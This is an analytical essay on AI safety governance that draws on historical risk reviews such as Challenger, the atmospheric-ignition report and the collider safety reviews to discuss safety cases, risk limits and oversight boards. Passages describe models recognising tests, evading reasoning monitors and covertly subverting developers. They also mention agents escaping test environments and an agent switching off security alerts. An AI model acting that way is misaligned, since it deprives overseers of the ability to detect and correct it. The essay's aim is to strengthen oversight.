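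Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped this pledge on 24 February. The company cited increased competition and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. It had also hoped the industry would come to agree about the risks, but it had not. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*).

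This is a serious argument, but it depends on how much one company's pause would raise the risk from others. Suppose that two companies each run a one per cent risk of a catastrophic escape. Together they create a risk of about two per cent, and if one of them pauses, the total falls to one. A pause makes matters worse only if it roughly doubles the other company's risk, which could happen if it gave a careless rival the lead, for example. Anthropic's statement gives a reason to expect some increase but no estimate of its size.

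In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. OpenAI's 2025 framework already allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. Yet an early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* had found conditions for halting development in all three policies it compared.

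Both companies have since slowed down without the pledge. OpenAI paused training, which it said put it at a competitive disadvantage, and Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, which it said was unrelated to any incident. But without the pledge, pauses are harder for outsiders to predict or demand. Anthropic's chief executive now wants some of this in law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for legislation, which would also apply to his rivals.

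### A safety case for internal deployment

A safety case has to explain why passing a set of tests makes a model safe, which a list of passed tests does not do. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety-critical industries used safety cases before AI developers did, and that each case concerns a system in a given context. The same model might be safe enough to read a company's code but not to edit it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to decisions about developing a system as well as releasing it.

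The main parts of a safety case are a claim, evidence, an argument and defeaters. The claim is what the team wants the reviewers to accept. The argument connects the claim to the evidence, and a defeater is a fact or doubt that would break that connection.

Suppose a team wants to let a new model edit the company's code for three months. The team claims that the model is very unlikely to do serious covert damage in that time, arguing that it will not try and that monitors would catch it if it did. To make this argument more detailed, the team could borrow four claims that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, is now testing at OpenAI. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes these claims, in which "subversion" means working covertly against the developer.

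| Supporting claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | Training data and records of corrections | A flawed task rewarded cheating and nobody noticed |
| Strong tests do not bring it out | Fixed tests, and AI auditors that keep changing the situation | The model recognises the tests |
| The model has not attempted it during internal use | Monitoring records from a limited trial | The monitors missed it |
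| The reasoning behind it would be detectable | Trials in which monitors read the model's reasoning | The model can plan without writing the plan down |

There is evidence of some of these defeaters. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor did, and in some trials it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

It is hard to predict how recognising a test will affect a model's behaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often reasoned about a test's purpose respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, whereas the usual fear is that models behave better when tested. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests still helped to rank them. But reviewers deciding whether to approve a model need to know how often it will misbehave, which they can't learn from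 a ranking.

A clean trial record is also limited evidence. If a model does 10,000 tasks and the monitors detect no attempts at subversion, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95 per cent confidence, even if the monitors catch every attempt. At 100,000 tasks a month, that would be up to 30 attempts a month. If the monitors catch only half of all attempts, the upper limit doubles to 60. Monitors that miss attempts would undermine both the third and fourth claims, so the case has fewer independent supports than the table suggests.

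The argument also has a gap, because none of the four claims covers an agent that weakens security without trying to subvert anyone. OpenAI has disclosed that one of its agents switched off security alerts after a user told it not to send Slack messages, because it took the instruction to include monitoring notifications. A reviewer who found this gap could ask for more evidence, refuse permission, or narrow the permission, for example by requiring a person to approve every change to the security systems. Narrowing the permission would make the claim easier to support.

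Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues against using safety cases to control the speed of AI development. In the system he has in mind, outside auditors judge a company's case for deploying a model, and the company halts if they find it unconvincing. He first objects that blocking deployments may come too late and ignores other dangers, such as the theft of a company's research methods. OpenAI's proposal to require documents during training partly answers this objection, but it doesn't address theft.

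His other main objection, which is harder to answer, is that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgement under heavy pressure to approve, and Westover expects companies to carry on dangerously with a stamp of approval. OpenAI's conduct gives this worry some support. In September it called safety cases an aspiration, but by early November, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), it required every research job in which a model acts as an agent to be linked to an approved safety case. Either the standard of argument rose very quickly, or "approved safety case" now means something more modest.

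Still, a weak safety case can be useful to a reviewer who is free to reject it, because the team has to write down its assumptions and someone else can then check them. The danger Westover describes arises when the reviewer has to prove the case wrong to stop the work.

### Challenger, Columbia and the burden of proof

NASA held formal reviews before every space shuttle launch. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA by telephone not to launch Challenger the next morning. The forecast was below freezing, and the engineers feared that the cold would make the rubber rings in the boosters' joints too stiff to seal them. They wanted to wait until it was at least 12°C (53°F), the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown.

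NASA's managers challenged the evidence, pointing out that hot gas had also leaked past a seal on a warm day. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected to inventing new launch criteria the day before a launch. Thiokol's managers then talked privately. One of them told the head of engineering to put on his management hat, and the company reversed its advice. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

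Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later told the presidential commission on the Challenger accident that he and his colleagues were expected to prove beyond doubt that the launch was unsafe. Normally the contractor had to show that it was ready to fly.

They couldn't have met that standard. The evidence fell far short of proving that the launch would fail, though it was ample reason to wait for a warmer day. By the commission's count, the rings had suffered heat damage on all four flights at 17°C (63°F) or below and on only three of the twenty warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of the four coldest flights all being among the seven damaged ones would have been (7 × 6 × 5 × 4) ÷ (24 × 23 × 22 × 21), or about one in 300. The commission drew its dividing line with hindsight, so this somewhat overstates the case, but the figures still supported a delay. With the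 same evidence, the decision depended on which side had to prove its point.

The discussion that evening had focused on the damaged flights, which hid the pattern. An earlier safeguard had also failed. In 1985 NASA made the seal problem a formal bar to launching, but Mulloy then waived the bar before each flight. Every safe return made the next waiver easier to justify. AI developers face a similar temptation when a model has behaved well so far, and OpenAI warns that evidence which justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

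Seventeen years later, a piece of insulating foam struck Columbia's wing during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not obtain them, and the shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February 2003, killing another seven people. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the engineers again had to prove that the situation was unsafe. They needed the pictures to do that, but the managers wanted evidence of danger before requesting them.

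The board called for an independent technical authority within NASA. It would be responsible for the technical requirements, and only it could grant exceptions to them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or costs. Mulloy could not have waived the bar on his own under this arrangement.

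Decision-makers can overrule independent advisers. In 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both advised against launching Discovery while a risk from foam remained. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, overruled them, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The flight went well, though that doesn't show he was right. But he knew about the objections when he decided, whereas the officials with the final say over Challenger in 1986 had not heard about the engineers' warning.

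OpenAI now puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, at least when an alarm goes off. Under the rules OpenAI described in August, if the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Under these rules, the 27 June responders could not have let the activity continue just because they knew the alert came from a hacking test.

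A review between stages can use the same default, so that the model stays at its current stage if the team has not answered the known defeaters by the decision date. Since no team can offer complete proof of safety, someone has to write down how much evidence is enough well before the decision. Mulloy's complaint was fair on that point, because the eve of a launch was a bad time to start setting a minimum temperature.

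## Checking a claim that catastrophe is very unlikely

Experts who want a project to go ahead sometimes assure the decision-maker that the worst outcome is nearly impossible. They may be right, but the decision-maker usually can't check the science. Physicists said this about the end of the world before the first atomic bomb test in the 1940s, and again before two large particle colliders started up. Their calculations are now public, so readers can see what the assurances were based on.

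### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller asked what an atomic bomb would do to the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse. If a bomb made the air hot enough, each fusion might set off more, until the whole atmosphere burned. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to lead the Los Alamos laboratory, went to consult his superior, Arthur Compton. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), the two concluded that only experiments could rule out this danger. Meanwhile, Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, calculated that ignition was incredibly unlikely.

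The first bomb test, Trinity, went ahead in July 1945, although nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Bethe later said that theory had settled the matter by then. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller himself wrote up the main analysis in 1946, in a secret Los Alamos report known as LA-602.

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" compares how fast fusing nitrogen would heat the air with how fast the hot air would lose energy as X-rays. The atmosphere is transparent to X-rays, so that energy escapes instead of heating the next layer of air. If losses exceed gains at every temperature, any fire dies out. The fusion rate had not been measured, so the paper assumes a high one, based on the physical size of the nuclei.

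The calculated losses exceeded the gains at every temperature, but their ratio, which the authors called the "safety factor", shrank as the air got hotter. Wiescher, in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*, quotes a passage in which they called it "disquieting" that the factor fell to about 1.6 just beyond 10 million electronvolts, or more than 100 billion degrees. Nuclear explosions heat the air to only a few million degrees.

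A safety factor of 1.6 means that fusion would have had to release energy 60 per cent faster than LA-602 assumed, at a temperature that no bomb then planned could reach. This is not a probability, and other scientists can check it. In the 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory measured the fusion rate with a purpose-built accelerator and found that it was lower than LA-602 had assumed. For security reasons, nobody told them directly why the data mattered.

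### Compton's "three in a million"

A different number became famous. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported in a Sunday supplement that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of catastrophe had been greater than three in a million, and that the calculations put it slightly lower.

Nobody has found such a calculation. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that LA-602 contains no estimate of the probability and nothing from which to derive one. Bethe told Kent through an intermediary in 2000 that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. But according to Horgan (2015), in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe wrote in the 1970s that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He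 Might Blow Up the World* reports that many of Buck's quotations match Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, so it is unclear how much of the interview took place. Kent thinks Compton probably did give Buck the figure, since he never corrected her.

The number is therefore useless as an estimate of the risk. If Compton meant it as a limit on acceptable risk, it was a very loose one. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three in a million chance of killing them all works out to about 7,000 expected deaths.

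Bethe also told Horgan that Compton never saw Bethe's calculations or Konopinski's much better ones. If so, a senior official had in mind a frightening number that nobody had calculated, and he had not read the analysis that would have reassured him.

The experts' wording would not have helped him much. Time quoted Bethe telling a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", and he later called it impossible. LA-602 says in its abstract, reproduced in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, that a self-sustaining reaction is not "likely" and, in the next sentence, that losses always exceed gains. Decision-makers should ask for the calculation and its assumptions, because they can't check a word like "unlikely".

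### The Brookhaven collider and the Moon

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory, in New York State, was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. A reader had written to a magazine to ask whether it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it would not, but he mentioned another speculative danger, the strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing "strange" quarks. A strangelet might convert every nucleus it touched into more strange matter until it had consumed the Earth. Wilczek called such a disaster "not plausible", but the press reported on it anyway.

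*The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts that the laboratory's director then asked the physicists Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe, Jack Sandweiss and Wilczek himself for a report. They finished by the end of September and saw no reason for delay. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that a delay could have benefited CERN, Brookhaven's European competitor.

The revised version of *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, sets out four conditions for a strangelet disaster. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it would have to last long enough to do harm, the collider would have to be able to make them, and they would have to carry a negative charge, which attracts nuclei. The paper gives theoretical reasons to doubt each condition and rests its case mainly on them.

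They also had evidence from nature. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been causing similar collisions for billions of years. They estimated that iron nuclei in cosmic rays have struck iron nuclei on the Moon's surface about 10²⁸ times without destroying the Moon.

A record like this limits how large the risk can be. Suppose N comparable collisions have happened in nature without a disaster. If the chance of disaster per collision were much greater than 1/N, one would almost certainly have happened by now. A collider that produces n collisions therefore has a total risk of at most about n/N. Another fear is that a collision might tip empty space into a different state and destroy everything. In that case N is about 10⁴⁷ and n is 2 × 10¹¹, so the risk is at most about 2 × 10⁻³⁶. This limit is approximate, because if the chance per collision were exactly 1/N, there would still have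 been a probability of about 37 per cent that no disaster had happened in nature.

The strength of the argument depends on how comparable cosmic-ray collisions are to those in a collider. A cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus on the Moon, so anything the collision creates flies onwards at great speed and may break up before it comes to rest. In a collider, two beams meet head-on and can leave their products almost at rest. Nobody had directly measured cosmic-ray nuclei as heavy as gold at the relevant energies either, so the Brookhaven paper had to rely on extrapolation.

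Dar, De Rujula and Heinz avoided the problem of speed by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. New stars would sweep up any slow strangelets and then explode, so the observed rate of exploding stars limits how many there can be. But this limit disappears if strangelets live long enough to do damage in a laboratory but decay before they reach a star. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, found several such loopholes but accepted that they left the theoretical arguments intact.

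Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom identified a subtler gap in 2005. If collisions did destroy planets, only the inhabitants of lucky planets would be alive to study the question, and they too would find a long record of survival. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this effect and still put the risk below one in a trillion a year. By then, RHIC had been running for five years, justified by the uncorrected argument.

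### Kent's objection to the reassurance

Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, objected to how both groups had interpreted their ceilings. On the Brookhaven group's second set of assumptions, the chance of destroying the Earth over ten years could have been as high as one in 10,000. The first version of the group's report described this as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent complained, the group removed the phrase, refined the ceiling to one in 100,000 and stated that it was not trying to decide what risk was acceptable.

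Dar and his colleagues put their main upper limit on the chance that RHIC would destroy the Earth at two in 100 million for a ten-year run. They also wrote that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, which is 50 million ten-year runs. Multiplying 50 million by two in 100 million gives one, so their figures were consistent with a high probability that RHIC would destroy the Earth at some point in those years.

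Kent then multiplied each ceiling by the six billion people alive at the time. Dar's gave up to 120 expected deaths, and Brookhaven's gave up to 60,000. Kent doubted that any government would have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. Alvaro De Rujula called the multiplication "absurd".

Kent said explicitly that a ceiling is not an estimate and that the true risk might be zero, so De Rujula's objection, which would have been fair against a prediction of 120 deaths, does not apply. The physicists had offered the ceilings as sufficient reassurance on their own, so it was fair to ask whether anyone would accept a risk that high. Kent's criticism does not weaken the theoretical case for RHIC's safety, but it is a much more serious criticism of the review process, because Brookhaven's website was still directing readers to the uncorrected report in April 2003.

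### CERN's layered argument

CERN faced the same question over the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which would reach higher energies than RHIC. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, repeated the cosmic-ray argument for the Earth, the Sun and dense stars. They also drew on results from RHIC, where collisions had produced particles much as simple models predicted, which made strangelet production unlikely.

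Wilczek argued in 1999 that colliders of that era could not make black holes, but later work in string theory undermined his assumptions. CERN's reviewers also reached a verdict of "safe", but for a different reason. They expected any tiny black hole to evaporate before it reached the walls of the detector.

Critics asked what would happen if black holes didn't evaporate, since nobody had ever seen one do so. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, who was also one of CERN's reviewers, answered with an argument in three layers:

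- Several different physical theories imply that tiny black holes evaporate quickly.
- If they don't evaporate, they probably can't lose their electric charge either. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago, so its survival counts against them.
- If they are both stable and uncharged, either they would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet has left, or cosmic rays would already have used them to destroy dense stars that astronomers can still see.

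Each layer matters only if the one before it fails. Adding layers like these helps much more than calculating an even smaller number from a single argument.

### Allowing for a mistake in the argument

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, put the probability of a black-hole disaster at less than 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to support a figure that low. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains how to adjust such an estimate for the chance that the argument behind it is wrong.

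Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. The argument is either sound or unsound, so the total probability of X is the probability that X happens and A is true, plus the probability that X happens and A is false. Each of these is the chance that A is true (or false) multiplied by the chance of X in that case:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

An expert's report supplies only P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if the reasoning is right. Suppose that this is one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. Then:

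P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The probability of catastrophe is about one in a million, a thousand times the stated figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

| Stated risk | Chance the argument is flawed | Chance of catastrophe if it is flawed | Corrected risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 10⁻⁴⁰ | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
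| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | About 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 10 |

Replacing one in a billion with 10⁻⁴⁰ barely changes the result. The correction matters little when the stated risk is large, so a decision-maker needs it mainly when the stated risk is very small.

One in 1,000 is a low estimate of the chance that an argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model which suggests that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all were scrutinised as closely as those in the top journals. Long arguments are even more likely to contain an error. Dar's strangelet calculation has about 30 steps, and if each step has a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about three in 1,000, far larger than the risk the calculation was meant to establish.

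### Castle Bravo

An argument can fail because its theory is wrong, its model leaves something out, or its arithmetic contains a mistake. The model was at fault in Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. The designers predicted a yield of four to eight megatons of TNT, but the bomb released 15. Newspaper figures from the time, given in Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation*, differ slightly but show a similar overshoot. The designers understood the physics but had left out the contribution of lithium-7, which turned out to supply most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

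The Bravo team were experts from Los Alamos, the laboratory that had produced LA-602, and they knew that the stakes were high. They needed a realistic prediction, whereas LA-602 had the advantage of calculating a worst case and could exaggerate every known danger. But exaggerating known reactions does not protect against an unknown one, and LA-602 had missed a reaction too. Neutrons from nuclear tests turned some of the nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon, and by the 1960s the proportion of this carbon in the atmosphere had doubled. This reaction did not ignite the air. LA-602 had left open a "distant probability" that burning might spread in some more complicated way, and it asked for further work.

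### What happens if the argument is wrong

The hardest term to estimate is P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. The Brookhaven report argued similarly that the assumptions defeating the cosmic-ray evidence do not make dangerous strangelets any more likely.

Ord and colleagues were less reassured about the LHC. If society would tolerate an average of 1,000 deaths from it, and the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw would still have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it overly bold to assume such a low figure without a further argument. This seems too pessimistic for colliders, because if one safety argument fails, others remain, and there is no good reason to expect a disaster. The warning is much stronger when there are no other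 arguments to rely on.

Some critics worry that the formula would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil is harmless. Ord and colleagues reply that when there is no plausible mechanism for disaster, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply the method to their own correction. Even if it has a 90 per cent chance of being mistaken, the one in a billion figure should still rise to about one in 10 million.

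They suggest having other people repeat the calculation and checking that separate theories lead to the same answer. One team should try to show that the project is dangerous while another assesses the risk neutrally, and each should criticise the other's work. A method that predicts great disasters should also predict smaller accidents, which happen often enough to check the predictions against.

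### Why AI has no equivalent bound

LA-602 worked because the same physical laws govern energy in every fireball. No known law limits what a trained AI model will try to do, or how much harm it could cause after an escape. There is also no natural record of advanced AI systems comparable to the billions of years of cosmic-ray collisions. Some models can detect that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result, a problem that does not arise when measuring how nitrogen reacts.

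The probabilities therefore have to come from expert judgement. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that rough estimates are unavoidable when doing nothing is one of the options, and compares AI with the Challenger launch, where the engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either. It also rejects the complaint that a tiny chance of vast harm could be used to block anything, because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Those claims have no better basis in physics than Clément Delangue's view that the risk is close to zero. A board should treat both as opinions and ask what evidence would change them.

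Instead of a physical bound, AI safety researchers offer a combination of safety cases, tests of what a model can do and tends to do, and several layers of protection. The correction for a flawed argument applies to these too, with larger probabilities. Suppose a safety case puts the chance of serious damage at one in 10,000, but there is a one in ten chance that the case is unsound, and if it is, the chance of damage is one in 100. The corrected risk is about 1.1 in 1,000, eleven times the stated figure. A developer can reduce this risk by adding a barrier that would hold even if the case were wrong, such as cutting off the model's network access. Adding a second AI monitor that misses the same things as the first would reduce it much less.

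AI developers have one advantage over the collider physicists, in that their small failures are common enough to count. If a company's reasoning implied that an AI would break out of its test environment once in a thousand years, the escapes of 2026 are strong evidence against that reasoning, even though none led to a catastrophe.

### Setting an acceptable level of risk

Kent noticed that nobody seemed to have seriously examined how unlikely a catastrophe must be before an experiment may go ahead. The answers he considered differ enormously.

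| Basis for the limit | Highest acceptable risk of killing everyone | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Compton's reported remark | 3 in a million, for the whole project | It was a wartime judgement, if he made it at all |
| The "asteroid test": no more than the natural risk of extinction by asteroid | About 1 in a billion a year | One danger does not justify adding another that people could avoid |
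| British rules on radioactive waste, scaled up to the world's population | Well below 10⁻¹⁵ a year | It leaves out the benefits of the research |
| The same rules, counting future generations | Well below 10⁻²² a year | People disagree about how much unborn lives should count |

The third limit follows from a rule that a waste site's yearly risk of killing about five people may not exceed one in a million. Killing six billion is more than a billion times worse, so the acceptable probability must be more than a billion times smaller. Most of the variation in the table comes from moral choices, on which physicists have no special authority.

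No AI developer could demonstrate any of these limits by testing. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a failure happens less than once in a billion trials, a company would need about three billion trials without a failure. A board that adopted the asteroid test and insisted on proof would in effect be banning the project. It might have good reasons for a ban, but it should be open about imposing one.

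The alternative is to set a limit on something measurable. If a board accepts a one in a million chance of catastrophe per training run, and assumes that one escape in a thousand would become catastrophic, then escapes have to be rarer than one in a thousand runs. About 3,000 trials without an escape could show this with 95 per cent confidence. The trials have to resemble the real run, which is the same difficulty the physicists had with the Moon. The share of escapes that would become catastrophic is a guess, so the board should publish it and check whether the project would still pass if the share were ten times higher.

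Kent wanted the limits agreed before anyone proposed a particular experiment, and debated by experts with no stake in it. When Brookhaven's first report came out, the collider was already built and nearly ready to run, and there was no agreed limit to compare the report's ceilings with. An AI company that sets its limit after seeing the test results will be under the same pressure to find that the model has passed.

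## Setting up an oversight board with the power to refuse

Agreeing on a risk limit in advance is of little use unless someone can hold the project to it. The scientific lead gains too much from approval to do this alone, so companies have set up oversight boards. Whether a board can refuse a project in practice depends on who appoints its members, what the project team must refer to it, what information it may see, whether it can veto or only advise, what happens if it does nothing, and who can overrule it.

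### Six bodies at the AI companies

OpenAI set up its Safety Advisory Group in December 2023. MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023) describes the original design, in which the group received reports on each model, the company's leaders made the decisions, and the board of directors could veto them. OpenAI later added the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company.

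Anthropic assigns oversight partly to one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer. It also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company and elect some of its directors. Google DeepMind uses councils of senior staff. Microsoft and OpenAI used to share a Deployment Safety Board, which had to approve the more capable models before either company deployed them.

The Safety and Security Committee has the most detailed public terms, because OpenAI needed two state attorneys general not to object to its 2025 restructuring. Not For Private Gain, a campaign run by lawyers from two advocacy groups, points out that OpenAI first planned a separate charity with no explicit connection to AI safety. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025)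 contain the final conditions.

| Body | Who appoints | What must go to it | What it may see | Advice or veto | If it does nothing | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leaders | Reports on a model before release | Those reports | Advice | Leaders can decide without it | OpenAI's leaders |
| OpenAI Safety and Security Committee | The Foundation's board | "Safety and security" matters, a term OpenAI has not defined in public | Whatever the company's directors see | Veto | Unclear | The Foundation's board could change its powers |
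| Anthropic Responsible Scaling Officer (2024 policy) | Anthropic | Reports on abilities and safeguards | Those reports, and staff complaints | Approval, jointly with the chief executive | The model waits | Anthropic's board |
| Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust | The existing trustees | No decision about a model | Notice of some major company actions | Neither, but it elects directors | Models go ahead | A large supermajority of shareholders |
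| Google DeepMind councils | Google | Response plans after an alert threshold | Test results and the plan | Approval of the plan | Unclear | Google's management |
| Microsoft–OpenAI Deployment Safety Board | Both companies | Models above a set capability, before deployment | Unclear | Approval | Deployment should wait | Unclear |

### Who appoints the members

Members who owe their seats to a project's leader will find it hard to refuse that leader. When OpenAI (2024) announced its safety committee, Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of its four members, and the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. OpenAI then added Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Altman left the committee later that year, and Kolter now chairs it.

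The Foundation's board chooses the committee. It also appoints and can remove the company's directors, which would be a powerful check if the two boards had different members. But Not For Private Gain (2026) found in September that Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. Two directors who joined both boards in July run businesses that are prominent OpenAI customers.

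The attorneys general had anticipated this. Delaware gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors who are not on the company's board. In September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. He and Kolter bring the number of such directors to two. California asked for one more "current" director to serve only the Foundation, and Christiano was not a director when OpenAI signed, so on a strict reading his appointment might not count. But a newcomer serves the purpose of the condition better than an existing director would.

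Directors who sit on both boards must ignore shareholders' financial interests when they decide safety and security questions, and they get yearly training on their duties. A rule about what directors may consider is hard to enforce, though, because a director can nearly always give a safety reason for a decision that also makes money.

Christiano should find it easier to refuse than most. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three years. He calls these subjective beliefs and does not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry is on track to make the risk acceptable. He also evaluates AI models for the US government. According to Cadena 3's *OpenAI incorpora a un destacado investigador crítico de la IA*, he will withdraw from OpenAI matters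 and model evaluations in his government work. This addresses the direct conflict of interest, but the government loses his help with some of its most important assessments.

Christiano was one of the first trustees at Anthropic, where the trustees elect their own successors. This stops the company's managers from filling the trust with friends, but if the trustees became complacent, they could keep choosing people like themselves.

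### What must go to the board, and what it may see

In its November account of how it manages risk, OpenAI wrote that its judgements about whether a model's protections are sufficient "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the committee. The word "may" lets the people who make those judgements decide whether to have them reviewed.

The committee's scope is also uncertain. Under California's terms, it has "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, through a contract OpenAI has not published. Both states' terms are clearer that it can halt a release, even one the company's own thresholds would allow. But the July tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face were not a release. According to Not For Private Gain, nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about the earlier breakouts, although OpenAI has said the committee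 is overseeing the investigation.

A company could fix this by listing events that staff can recognise without judging how dangerous they are. The list might include any test with safeguards switched off, any agent that reaches the internet without permission, and any restart after such an escape. Whoever resumed testing on 7 July would have known that they were restarting after an escape.

Kolter has the right to attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and to receive the safety information that the directors receive. But the directors are unlikely to have been given the May message traffic, since it did not reach even the July response leaders. To learn of something like that, a board needs its own people who can talk to staff and read incident records.

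Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the part-time committee has any dedicated staff. The Foundation could get them under the agreement with California, which requires the company to supply the people and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two sides disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, has shown little sign of wanting to use this provision. He testified in 2026 that the non-profit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part that "ensures safety".

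The Safety Advisory Group depends on reports from OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests models for catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July, but OpenAI insists that the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Advice, approval and silence

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations, whereas the board committee, according to OpenAI's (2025) summary of its safety commitments, can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. Under the 2023 version of the company's Preparedness Framework, its leaders could also decide without the group, which could not "filibuster".

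A reasonable compromise is to give the board a veto over a short list of dangerous steps and let it advise on everything else. If the board can only advise, a decision-maker can ignore it even when its members are eminent, as President Truman did with his advisers when he approved the hydrogen bomb programme in 1950. The reasons to limit the veto are that part-time members know less than the staff and suffer little from a mistaken refusal, and that a team may speak more openly to an adviser than to someone who can cancel its project.

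Anthropic's 2024 policy required both the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to approve a model once it had reached certain levels of ability. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, became Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024 while also serving as chief science officer. He certainly understood the models, but the arrangement made the scientific lead responsible for the safety approval.

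A board may also fail to decide, perhaps because its members are travelling or the evidence arrives the night before a launch. The project then has to wait if it needs the board's approval, but it goes ahead if the board only has the power to halt it. OpenAI's public terms include both an approval right and a power to halt, so they do not settle whether a release can go ahead without a decision. Kolter has testified that requests for more data before a final review sometimes delayed models, which suggests that releases wait for the committee in practice.

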